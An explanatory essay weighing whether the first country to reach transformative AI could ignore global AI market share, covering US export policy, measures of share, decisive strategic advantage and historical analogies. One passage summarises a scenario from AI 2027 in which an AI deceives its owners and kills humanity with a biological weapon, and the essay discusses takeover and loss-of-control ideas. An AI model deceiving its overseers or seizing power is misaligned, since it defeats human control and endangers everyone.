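# Does reaching transformative AI first make global market share irrelevant?

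## Two ways to measure who is ahead in AI

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and American officials usually describe their rivalry as a race. There is less agreement on how to measure who is ahead. Some people compare the most capable AI system each country has built and ask how long the country behind would need to catch up. Others compare how much of the world's AI runs on each country's chips, data centres and models. The two measures can put different countries ahead, and they lead to different policies. A government that cares mainly about having the best system will want scarce chips to go to its own laboratories, while one that cares mainly about adoption will want to sell them to every customer it can trust.

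### The best system

The most capable AI systems at a given time make up the *frontier*. A few companies build them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. The main physical input to frontier AI is *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs it. Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions then takes more chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), whose best-known designer is the American company Nvidia.

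The value of a lead at the frontier depends on how capable frontier systems could become. Writers on AI use four terms for the possibilities.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most economically useful cognitive work as well as people can. A single system would probably qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software about as well as the people who do those jobs now.

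*Automated AI research* is narrower than AGI. It means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. For example, a group of systems might think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code, run the experiment and build whatever worked into the next model, while the human staff read the results. Such systems might still be very bad at other work, such as negotiating a lease, so automated AI research could arrive before AGI.

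*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, including mathematics, drug design and military planning. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it is better than people only at chess.

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, however intelligent the system is. If AI-run laboratories and factories multiplied a country's output within a decade or two, that AI would be transformative even if people still did some things better.

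According to Segal, many leaders of the frontier companies expect model performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and compute, and on that assumption superintelligence could come within three to five years. He adds that this is not a given and that other researchers are more sceptical. If developers could use advanced models to work on AI development itself, he writes, the systems could improve themselves rapidly. The gap between the AI powers and "middle powers" such as India, Japan and the European Union could then widen, and the middle powers would never catch up. People who measure the race by the best system apply the same reasoning to the second-placed great power. If AI speeds up AI development, a country a few months behind today could later be too far behind to catch up.

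This measure is hard to apply because outsiders can test only the systems that companies let them use. Segal points out that most of the knowledge about what the models can do is inside the companies. A ranking of public models may therefore put the wrong laboratory or country first.

### The largest share

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, proposed a figure for the other measure, market share, in a speech in Washington in June 2025. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he divided the race into three parts: out-innovating the competition, building the most infrastructure, and building the largest "ecosystem" of partners who use American technology. On the third, he said that if in five years "American technology is, say, 80 percent of global compute, that's winning in my view". He thought Washington's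 habit of restricting and controlling technology made this harder, since technology companies win by getting people to adopt their products. But he also said that advanced chips should be kept from America's adversaries.

Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, told Axios in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* that the race was about the whole AI *stack*, meaning the chips, the models and the applications that run on them, and about getting most of the world to use the American one. He said that "the metric is market share" for judging who is winning. He made the same case in New Delhi in February 2026. *US wants India to build on American AI stack* (Goreja, 2026) reports that Krishnan told his audience India could keep its strategic autonomy, add its own languages and culture, and run the models on machines in India,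 but that Washington wanted everyone to build on the American stack.

Both men have since left their posts, Sacks in March 2026 (*White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, The Straits Times) and Krishnan a few months later (*Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*, The Straits Times). Both continued to advise the administration from outside.

Those who care about market share have reasons beyond sales. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes that line with approval and warns that within a few years Beijing could offer developing countries a complete Chinese stack and so bind them to Chinese technical standards.

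The *installed base* would bind customers to a supplier. It consists of the AI products and infrastructure already in use, and the habits, software and contracts that people have built around them. Suppose a hospital group has spent three years on one country's cloud. Its staff know the tools, its patient records feed into them, and its contract has four years to run. If another country offers a better system, the group may well stay, because moving would mean rewriting software and retraining nurses. An ecosystem of many such customers gives a supplier some protection against a rival with a better product, though how much depends on the size of the rival's advantage.

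Sacks and Krishnan still care about the frontier. Sacks put innovation first on his list, and he wanted the United States to have far more compute than China. American Global Strategies likewise calls for both innovation and global adoption. They differ from the first camp in believing that adoption has a value of its own, which a better laboratory cannot replace.

### The American export programme

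The US government acts on that belief through the American AI Exports Program, which helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. In November 2026 it named the first 33 groups of companies that will get this help. The programme is based on Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025. It aims to see American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide", according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

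Each group, or consortium, had to offer a package covering five layers: hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), a lawyers' note, explains that Chinese companies may not join and that packages must exclude Chinese technology from all the key layers. American commercial diplomats then show the packages to foreign buyers, who can choose among them. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the other benefits, including faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

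Companies sent in 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 winning consortia. The Commerce Department planned to open a second route on 30 November for groups that want to bid for a single foreign deal without offering the full stack. By then the department was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", but the label covers AI products that companies sell today, not superintelligence in the sense given above.

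It is too early to tell whether the programme will change anyone's market share. Selection brings government support but no contracts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If most of the deals are of that kind, American firms would have had those customers without the programme. The government also limits its own pursuit of market share. On the day the Commerce Department named the consortia, it also moved to tighten the rules on selling AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

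### What "market share" can mean

In this debate, *market share* means the share of the world's AI use, or of the chips and clouds it runs on, that one country's firms supply. Sacks counts compute, while Krishnan suggested counting *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Others might count cloud capacity or money, and these measures may give different answers.

The two measures can give very different results. In an invented example, a bank in Nairobi builds a customer assistant on a Chinese *open-weight* model, one that its developer has published for anyone to download and run for free. The bank rents servers from a company in the Gulf, which filled its data centre with Nvidia chips.

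| What one counts | Which country gains share |
|---|---|
| Chips sold | The United States |
| Cloud capacity | The Gulf state |
| Model use, in tokens | China |
| Revenue | The United States for the chips, the Gulf state for the rent, China nothing |

If there were many thousands of users like the bank, a country could lead the world in model use while earning almost nothing from it. American Global Strategies thinks China is pursuing something like this, with its firms giving away capable models that are gaining ground abroad on cost and accessibility, if not yet on capability. Conversely, a country whose firms sell expensive subscriptions to a few large corporations could lead on revenue and trail on use. Gaining one kind of share can even reduce another, which is part of a dispute between Krishnan and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over whether selling American chips to China helps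 Chinese models compete.

Tokens are also hard to count. Axios calls Krishnan's idea aspirational, particularly for the Chinese stack. A cloud company can meter usage on its own servers, but when a firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware, no one has to report the usage. Token counts also don't measure the value of the work, since a long, idle chat may use more tokens than fixing a fault in a power grid's software.

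Compute looks like a more solid measure, but Sacks's 80 percent target depends heavily on what counts as American compute. Segal reports that in May 2025, the month before the speech, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of GPUs that work together) and China had about 15 percent. If compute belongs to the country where the machines are, and cluster performance is a rough stand-in for compute, Sacks was asking for a gain of five percentage points. If it belongs to the country that designed the chips, the target may already have been met. Other countries, including China, held the remaining 25 percent, and only a fifth of that had to run on American chips to bring the total to 80. Chinese technology companies were themselves buying from Nvidia at the time, and Axios reported Beijing's order to stop only later. If the target had already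 been met, the United States would only have to keep its share.

According to Mondaq, the export programme counts a consortium's hardware as American if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, and the firm behind the model must be at least 51 percent American-owned. A package could therefore count as fully American even if foreign factories supplied nearly half the value of its hardware.

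Market share also depends on the period measured. Suppose the world has 100 data centres, all with American chips, and builds 20 more this year, 12 of them with Chinese chips. China then has 60 percent of the year's sales but only 10 percent of the installed base. An exporter worried about future business would look at annual sales, while a government that wants to know whom it could soon cut off would look at the installed base.

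Which kind of market share matters therefore depends on what a country wants to use it for. Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute. Such a threat works only if the firm controls something the customer cannot easily replace, such as a cloud service. A free model already on the customer's own machines gives its maker much less leverage, though it may still spread the maker's standards and habits. Revenue also matters because it can pay for the next generation of systems and so affect who leads at the frontier.

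Some of those who judge the race by the best system claim that the first country to reach transformative AI, most likely by automating AI research, would pull so far ahead that earlier market share, by any of these measures, would no longer matter. They think its lead might even amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. If they are right, effort spent on winning customers abroad is wasted, or harmful where it diverts scarce chips from the leader's own laboratories. If they are wrong, a country could build the best system and still lose influence to a rival whose technology the rest of the world uses.

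## The argument and the people who make it

The claim that the first country to reach transformative AI can ignore market share is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. Automated AI research makes AI progress much faster than before.
2. The first country to have it keeps a lead long enough to matter.
3. That country can turn its better AI into economic and military power.
4. Suppliers, allies and rivals cannot stop it.
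5. Power of that kind overrides any advantage that another country gets from its installed base.

If all five are true, a country's market share when automated AI research arrives does not affect who ends up ahead. The argument applies equally whether China or the United States gets there first.

Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If a person gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. But a false premise would not prove that market share matters. If customers could change supplier in an afternoon, for example, share would be worth little regardless of what AI labs achieved.

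### What follows if a premise is false

If AI research does not speed up much, the leading country may stay ahead, but it pulls away slowly, so a rival with many customers has years to earn revenue and set standards. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI progress would accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerated, they thought, Washington should tighten its chip controls as far as it could enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts that the choice depends on this question but concludes that progress had levelled off, so American firms should not give up the world's largest chip market.

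That answer dates from February 2026 and looks weaker now, because progress since then is hard to call a plateau. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published in May, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own model, and a month of bug fixes does not show that superintelligence is near.

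If the leader cannot keep its lead, both countries soon have the same capability, and other differences between them, which could include market share, decide the outcome. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points to the atomic bomb. Many of the people who developed it expected a lasting American advantage, but the monopoly ended after four years.

If capability does not turn into power, the leader has excellent research and little else. Its AI might design a better battery in a day, but the country might then wait three years for a factory to make it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. A shortage of compute could slow AI progress itself, while building times and regulations could stop AI from changing the economy quickly. The second kind would weaken the leader as a power without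 slowing its research. A country with a slightly worse model already in use in its ports and hospitals might then benefit more from AI than the leader.

If others can stop the leader, its advantage lasts only as long as they allow it. A foreign company might refuse to supply a machine that the leader needs to make chips. A rival might attack data centres. *My Takeaways* imagines China considering such an attack if it expected to reach superintelligence three months after America. Market share could help the leader, since allies that depend on its technology have a reason to keep supplying it.

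The premise about the installed base needs its own defence, but it is easy to overlook because it seems to follow from the premise about power. In the 1990s the United States had no military equal, and Americans still bought Japanese cars. Those cars gave Japan no leverage over the United States, but foreign AI that ran a country's banks and electricity grid might give its supplier considerable leverage. Someone who accepts the argument has to believe that the leader could replace such systems or would be strong enough to tolerate them.

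### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that machines could speed up the design of machines. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with a gifted person's intelligence, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

Good gave the idea its best-known form three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition, quoted in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*,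 that the machine would have to be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Good also thought that someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument is about humanity and its machines, and it doesn't involve one country getting ahead of another.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists him among several writers who have argued that the first state or private group to build one could take over the world.

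The idea spread in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three beliefs became popular in policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) compares the thinking behind Biden's chip policy to the race for the atomic bomb. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a sceptical essay, says that Sullivan, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the former Trump official Matt Pottinger think reaching AGI first would bring America an overwhelming long-term advantage.

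It is less clear how much of American policy these beliefs explain. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, suggests in his *2025 letter* that hopes of a decisive strategic advantage help to explain the 2022 chip controls. But the government announced them that October, before ChatGPT came out. The historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings cites, traces them to the narrower judgement that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. An official could believe that without expecting anyone to dominate the world.

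Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the general case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts with billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. They could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would take over physical work, and economic growth might reach tens of percent a year. Over ten years, an economy growing by 30 percent a year becomes almost fourteen times as large, while one growing by 3 percent becomes about a third larger. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the leaders' output to dwarf everyone else's within a decade at most. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, even over a nuclear power. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a lead of a few months might be enough, because the leader could have far better systems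 while its rival's were still roughly human-level.

Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down. He also doesn't assume that America will win. China could build power stations faster and steal the algorithms, or copy a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion. He wants a long lead partly for safety. If a country stopped for six months to check that its systems were under control, it would lose a two-month lead but keep most of a two-year one.

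*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains its models to be good at AI research and keeps the best ones for its own use. In early 2026, the models help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could alone. By June 2027 they make this work ten times faster, and by September about fifty times. China steals one of the models in February 2027 but is two months behind in August. Its AI then speeds up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for America's. The story measures the race mainly in research speed and compute. In August 2027, China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent.

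A story like this can show how the premises might fit together, but it is not evidence that they are true. When its writers published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but even then their median forecasts were somewhat later.

None of these four works states the conclusion about market share outright. Good's essay bears on it only when combined with the later steps. Bostrom's reasoning implies it, since a country that could dominate the world could presumably also change what the world buys. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* imply it more strongly, because they treat the rivalry between America and China in detail. When Aschenbrenner explains how China could catch up, he discusses chips, electricity, algorithms and spies, but not foreign customers.

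Writers who state the conclusion are often describing someone else's view. Wang explains why chip controls make sense to someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage. The controls may push Chinese companies to invent alternatives to American technology, but this "barely matters" if the contest will be over in years rather than decades. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes, as a critic, the belief that the first country across the finish line wins a permanent advantage. Drexel says that many American leaders hold a similar view by default, often without stating it.

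The Effective Altruism Forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* comes close to this conclusion with an argument about timing. Policies for building chip factories take effect over a decade. If a fast takeoff happens before 2028, they will come too late to change where the chips are. The same reasoning would apply to any market position that takes ten years to build.

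Wang also heard looser versions of the argument at parties. At one in San Francisco, someone told him that there was no need to worry about the future of manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us", and at another he heard the same about climate change. Two remarks do not show how many people think this way, and neither was about market share. But if superintelligence will repair any industrial weakness later, there is little point in working on market share now.

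### Three strengths of the claim

People who call market share irrelevant could mean three things, and each leads to different decisions. Suppose an American cloud company can win a ten-year contract with the Brazilian government, but only by using chips that an American laboratory wants for research.

In the most extreme version of the argument, market share has no effect on who ends up ahead, either before the breakthrough or after it, so the contract makes no difference. The people Wang met come closest to holding this view. It is hard to defend, because customers help to pay for research. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute. Without customers, it would have to raise nearly all of that money elsewhere. The five premises do not support this version either, because they concern what happens once a country has automated AI research, and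 having customers might affect which country that is.

A more careful version is that market share matters only as a means of reaching transformative AI first, and the five premises can establish no more than this. The cloud company should then ask whether the profit from Brazil will buy more research than the chips would have done, and ignore Brazil's loyalty in 2035. A government that thinks this way might also turn down a very profitable sale of chips to its main rival, because the sale would help the rival more than the money would help its own laboratories.

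The mildest version of the argument is that capability matters more than market share, but market share still matters. The laboratory usually gets the chips first, but selling to Brazil has some value of its own, and a large enough contract could be worth a small delay in research.

Anthropic takes this last position in its May 2026 paper. It describes the competition between the United States and China as having four fronts:

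- *Intelligence*: which countries develop the most capable models.
- *Domestic adoption*: which countries make the best use of AI in their own businesses and public services.
- *Global distribution*: which countries supply the AI stack that the world economy runs on.
- *Resilience*: which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first, partly because better models attract customers, but it says that intelligence "alone is not sufficient". It thinks China could make up for having slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. It also expects the contest to continue, and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

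Anthropic therefore doesn't accept that capability overrides an installed base, at least when the capability gap is small. Other parts of the paper are closer to the stronger claim. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity", wants to lock in a lead of one to two years, and expects a compute advantage to compound into a durable lead in AI. If the lead kept growing, global distribution might eventually stop mattering. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories that its proposed chip controls would hold back.

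### How the view relates to its rivals

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One of them, the "dominance doctrine", is close to the argument above. Its supporters expect automated AI research to turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader would then use its AI to develop new weapons and expand production until it is strong enough to shut down every other country's AI programme. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumes the leader can control the AI it has built, which was also Good's condition.

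People who hold the "extinction doctrine" agree about the speed and the power but expect humans to lose control, in which case neither market share nor coming first would matter. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, the United States uses its superintelligence to build robots rapidly, and the AI, which has been deceiving its owners, kills everyone with a biological weapon. People can therefore agree that market share will not matter and still disagree about whether to race. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race partly because humans could lose control of the AI. They also warn that America might lose the race, and that fear of falling behind could start a war.

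The "replacement doctrine" is the view that AI will take over some or most human tasks without allowing one country to prevail over all the others. On this view, AI is a very large industry, and market share matters for the same reasons as in other industries. Krishnan's proposal to judge the race by market share fits most easily here, as does the position of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to the Internet Governance Project, Huang thinks chip controls are futile because China can combine large amounts of computing power anyway. He also thinks they will make America lose its global lead by depriving its companies, which include Nvidia, of markets and profits.

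The camps overlap, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. They quote a fundraising pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This prediction applies the dominance doctrine to companies, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later paper, which describes a continuing contest. Anthropic wrote the pitch for investors and the paper for policymakers, so the difference may not reflect a change of mind.

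Drexel divides opinion by a different question, whose values AI will carry. People who expect one country to pull far ahead assume its values will spread by themselves. Others think the tools people use carry values, so a country has to get its tools adopted. A third group hopes the great powers will negotiate rules. Drexel worries that cheap Chinese models could outsell slightly better American ones and spread authoritarian habits. Market share could then affect how people live even where it did not affect which country was stronger. But his own example of the internet shows that adoption is not enough to spread a country's values. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China adopted it and used it for surveillance and censorship.

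Wang objects to the argument because he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. America would then keep a monopoly only if its advantage were decisive at once. Sam Roggeveen, replying to Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks how much being first matters depends on what kind of struggle the two countries are in. It mattered greatly who built the atomic bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. If the rivalry over AI is more like the Cold War, both countries could have very advanced systems for decades and compete for customers throughout that time.

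## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom counts a strategic advantage as decisive if it would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). By this standard, a country could lead the world in AI, be richer than every other country and win most of its disputes, yet still lack a decisive strategic advantage because one rival could refuse its demands and survive.

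Territory, money and allies could contribute to the advantage alongside technology, and so could a large installed base abroad, if it let a country switch off its rivals' banks. Bostrom also sets no minimum duration. Other writers have stricter tests. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, borrow a definition from a forthcoming work by Coates: the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. A country that could rule the world for only five years might meet Bostrom's definition but not Coates's.

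The holder must also be able to act as a unit. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people might control them. If an American laboratory sold its best model to every government and company in the world, the US government still could not command the customers' copies unless it could change them or shut them off.

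Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from using it to create a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, so a singleton need not be a dictatorship. Countries could therefore form one by agreement, without any of them dominating the others first. A singleton might interfere very little with daily life. Companies could still compete for customers, but their market shares would not decide who held the highest power.

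### The gap and the length of the takeoff

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's. In the historical technology races he looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. How much such a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

Suppose the second country is six months behind. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before the follower starts and has more than five months as the only owner of a superintelligence. If it lasts ten years, the two countries' takeoffs overlap almost entirely, and the leader may never be far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts about a year, the leader could gain a dominant lead or fail to. If progress accelerates during the takeoff, most of the improvement comes near the end, so even a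 follower that has begun its own takeoff might be far behind when the leader finishes.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a reply for Grace's reading group, doubts that the gap would get so large. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group with better technology would also have to out-produce a much larger world. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely.

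Christiano's figure is much less reassuring when applied to states. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would need to become only a little more than three times as productive to exceed the output of all the others combined. Out-producing other countries would still fall far short of ruling them, particularly when some have nuclear weapons.

### Lesser advantages

A *first-mover advantage* is what a company or country gains by being early, and it usually fades as others catch up. It cannot make market share irrelevant, because the advantage often consists of market share and the installed base that comes with it.

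Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed the term *major strategic advantage* for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He was thinking of an AI that might act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without taking over. A state with this advantage might win concessions by threatening terrible damage. But it could not govern its rivals or supply their customers, so it would have little effect on whose chips and models people used.

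A *decisive military advantage* comes closer to making market share irrelevant. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says superintelligence would give its first owner this advantage only if military capability advanced very quickly and the new weapons undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner contrasts superintelligence with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, where a country that falls behind can compensate with strengths elsewhere. If a leader could easily defeat any rival, the rival could no longer use its installed base to resist. For example, it could not safely threaten to shut down the power grid of one of the leader's allies. But its companies might go on selling to that ally for decades, unless the leader was willing to use or threaten force to stop the sales.

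RAND uses *decisive economic advantage* to mean a lead that feedbacks in the economy keep widening, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time. Such a lead could make an old market position worthless if the leader's products became so much better and cheaper that customers abandoned everyone else's. The possibility of such a lead could also make market share more important in the years before, because revenue from customers may be one of the feedbacks.

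### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American stockpile was tiny for most of that time. The US government later declassified the figures below. Some published estimates are higher, such as 235 weapons for 1949.

| Year | Weapons in stock | What happened |
|---|---|---|
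| 1945 | 2 | Japan surrenders after two atomic bombings |
| 1946 | 9 | The Soviet Union opposes an American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists tighten their hold on Poland after a rigged election |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists take over Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union lifts the blockade in May and tests a bomb in August |

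The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It probably also made Stalin more cautious about attacking Western Europe. It did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe, stop the Soviet bomb project or keep the Communists from winning the Chinese civil war.

One explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. One reader commenting on Grace's summary similarly argued that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have answered an atomic attack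 by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another reader thought that an early attack, followed by rapid production of more bombs, could have given the United States control of the world.

American leaders were also unwilling to use the bombs they had. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, President Truman supplied the city by air. He sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The shortage of bombs was also partly avoidable. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists went home after the war and production slowed, which a government seeking world domination would presumably have prevented.

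Finally, the monopoly was short. The American stockpile more than tripled in the monopoly's last year and reached about 300 bombs in 1950, so the United States was getting a large arsenal just as the Soviet Union got the bomb. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu 2022), a student dissertation, adds that a rival needs less time to acquire the means to resist than the leader needs to acquire the means to dominate. The Soviet Union could make attacking it far more dangerous without matching the American arsenal.

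The Harmon committee's estimate is good evidence that the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage over the Soviet Union, at least until 1949. It is much harder to say whether it could have built one had it set out to do so in 1945. In 1948, while it still had its nuclear monopoly, the United States began the Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe about $13 billion over four years, partly to bind those economies to its own. American leaders evidently still thought economic ties were important, even with sole possession of the most powerful weapon.

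### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's advantage in the nineteenth century was broader and lasted much longer. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 23 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, with around 2 percent of the world's people. It also had the strongest navy and the largest empire. Yet it could not stop Prussia from uniting Germany by force between 1864 and 1871, and by 1913, on Bairoch's estimates, both Germany and the United States manufactured more than Britain.

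British technology spread abroad despite laws meant to contain it. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but the cotton-spinner Samuel Slater memorized the design of the spinning machines and sailed for America in 1789. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a common view that AI will develop in the same way, with continuous growth across many projects that acquire each other's advances through trade and theft.

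*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* replies that imitators during the Industrial Revolution had decades to work in and a whole economy to steal ideas from. During an AI takeoff, a single company could hoard its ideas, and its rivals might have only a few years or months to get them. But a project that doesn't sell its innovations gives up revenue, and a competitor that does sell may overtake it. A country would therefore find it hard to pursue both a decisive strategic advantage and world market share with the same technology, because selling it gives others a chance to copy it.

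Britain dominated countries that had not industrialised. In India it controlled the government and set the tariffs, and cheap machine-made cloth from Lancashire took over much of a market that Indian weavers had supplied for centuries. India's large installed base of skills and looms gave it little protection. Historians still argue about how much of the damage came from cheaper cloth and how much from British rule.

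Whether a technological lead is decisive depends heavily on how far the other side has also advanced. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. In 1914 the British met a German army with the same kinds of weapons, and the war lasted four years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about AI using numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose best AI was at level 15, but not one whose best AI was at level 29. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that if the military gains from superintelligence came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity.

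An installed base of AI products can improve over time. A bank that rents a Chinese model through a Chinese cloud in 2026 would probably be using a much better one in 2029, without having changed supplier. The leader's advantage in 2029 therefore depends on how far apart the two countries' systems are that year. People who call market share irrelevant sometimes compare the leader's future AI with the products its rival sells today instead.

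### Twice, ten times and a thousand times as good

Suppose the leader's AI does the same work as its rival's for half the price. A hospital group pays the rival $10 million a year for AI. Switching to the leader would cost $20 million in programming and $10 million in retraining and contract penalties. If the leader's AI does the programming, that part falls to $10 million, so the group would spend $20 million to save $5 million a year. Recovering that money would take four years, so the group may well stay with the rival.

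If the leader's AI is ten times as good, switching costs the hospitals $12 million and saves them $9 million a year, so it pays for itself in 16 months. Many customers would switch. If the AI is a thousand times as good, switching still takes about 14 months to pay for itself, because the hospitals cannot save more than the $10 million a year they were spending, and better AI does not shorten the retraining or cancel the penalties. The difference between ten and a thousand hardly matters to this customer, unless the better AI can also do something new, such as cure diseases that the old one could not.

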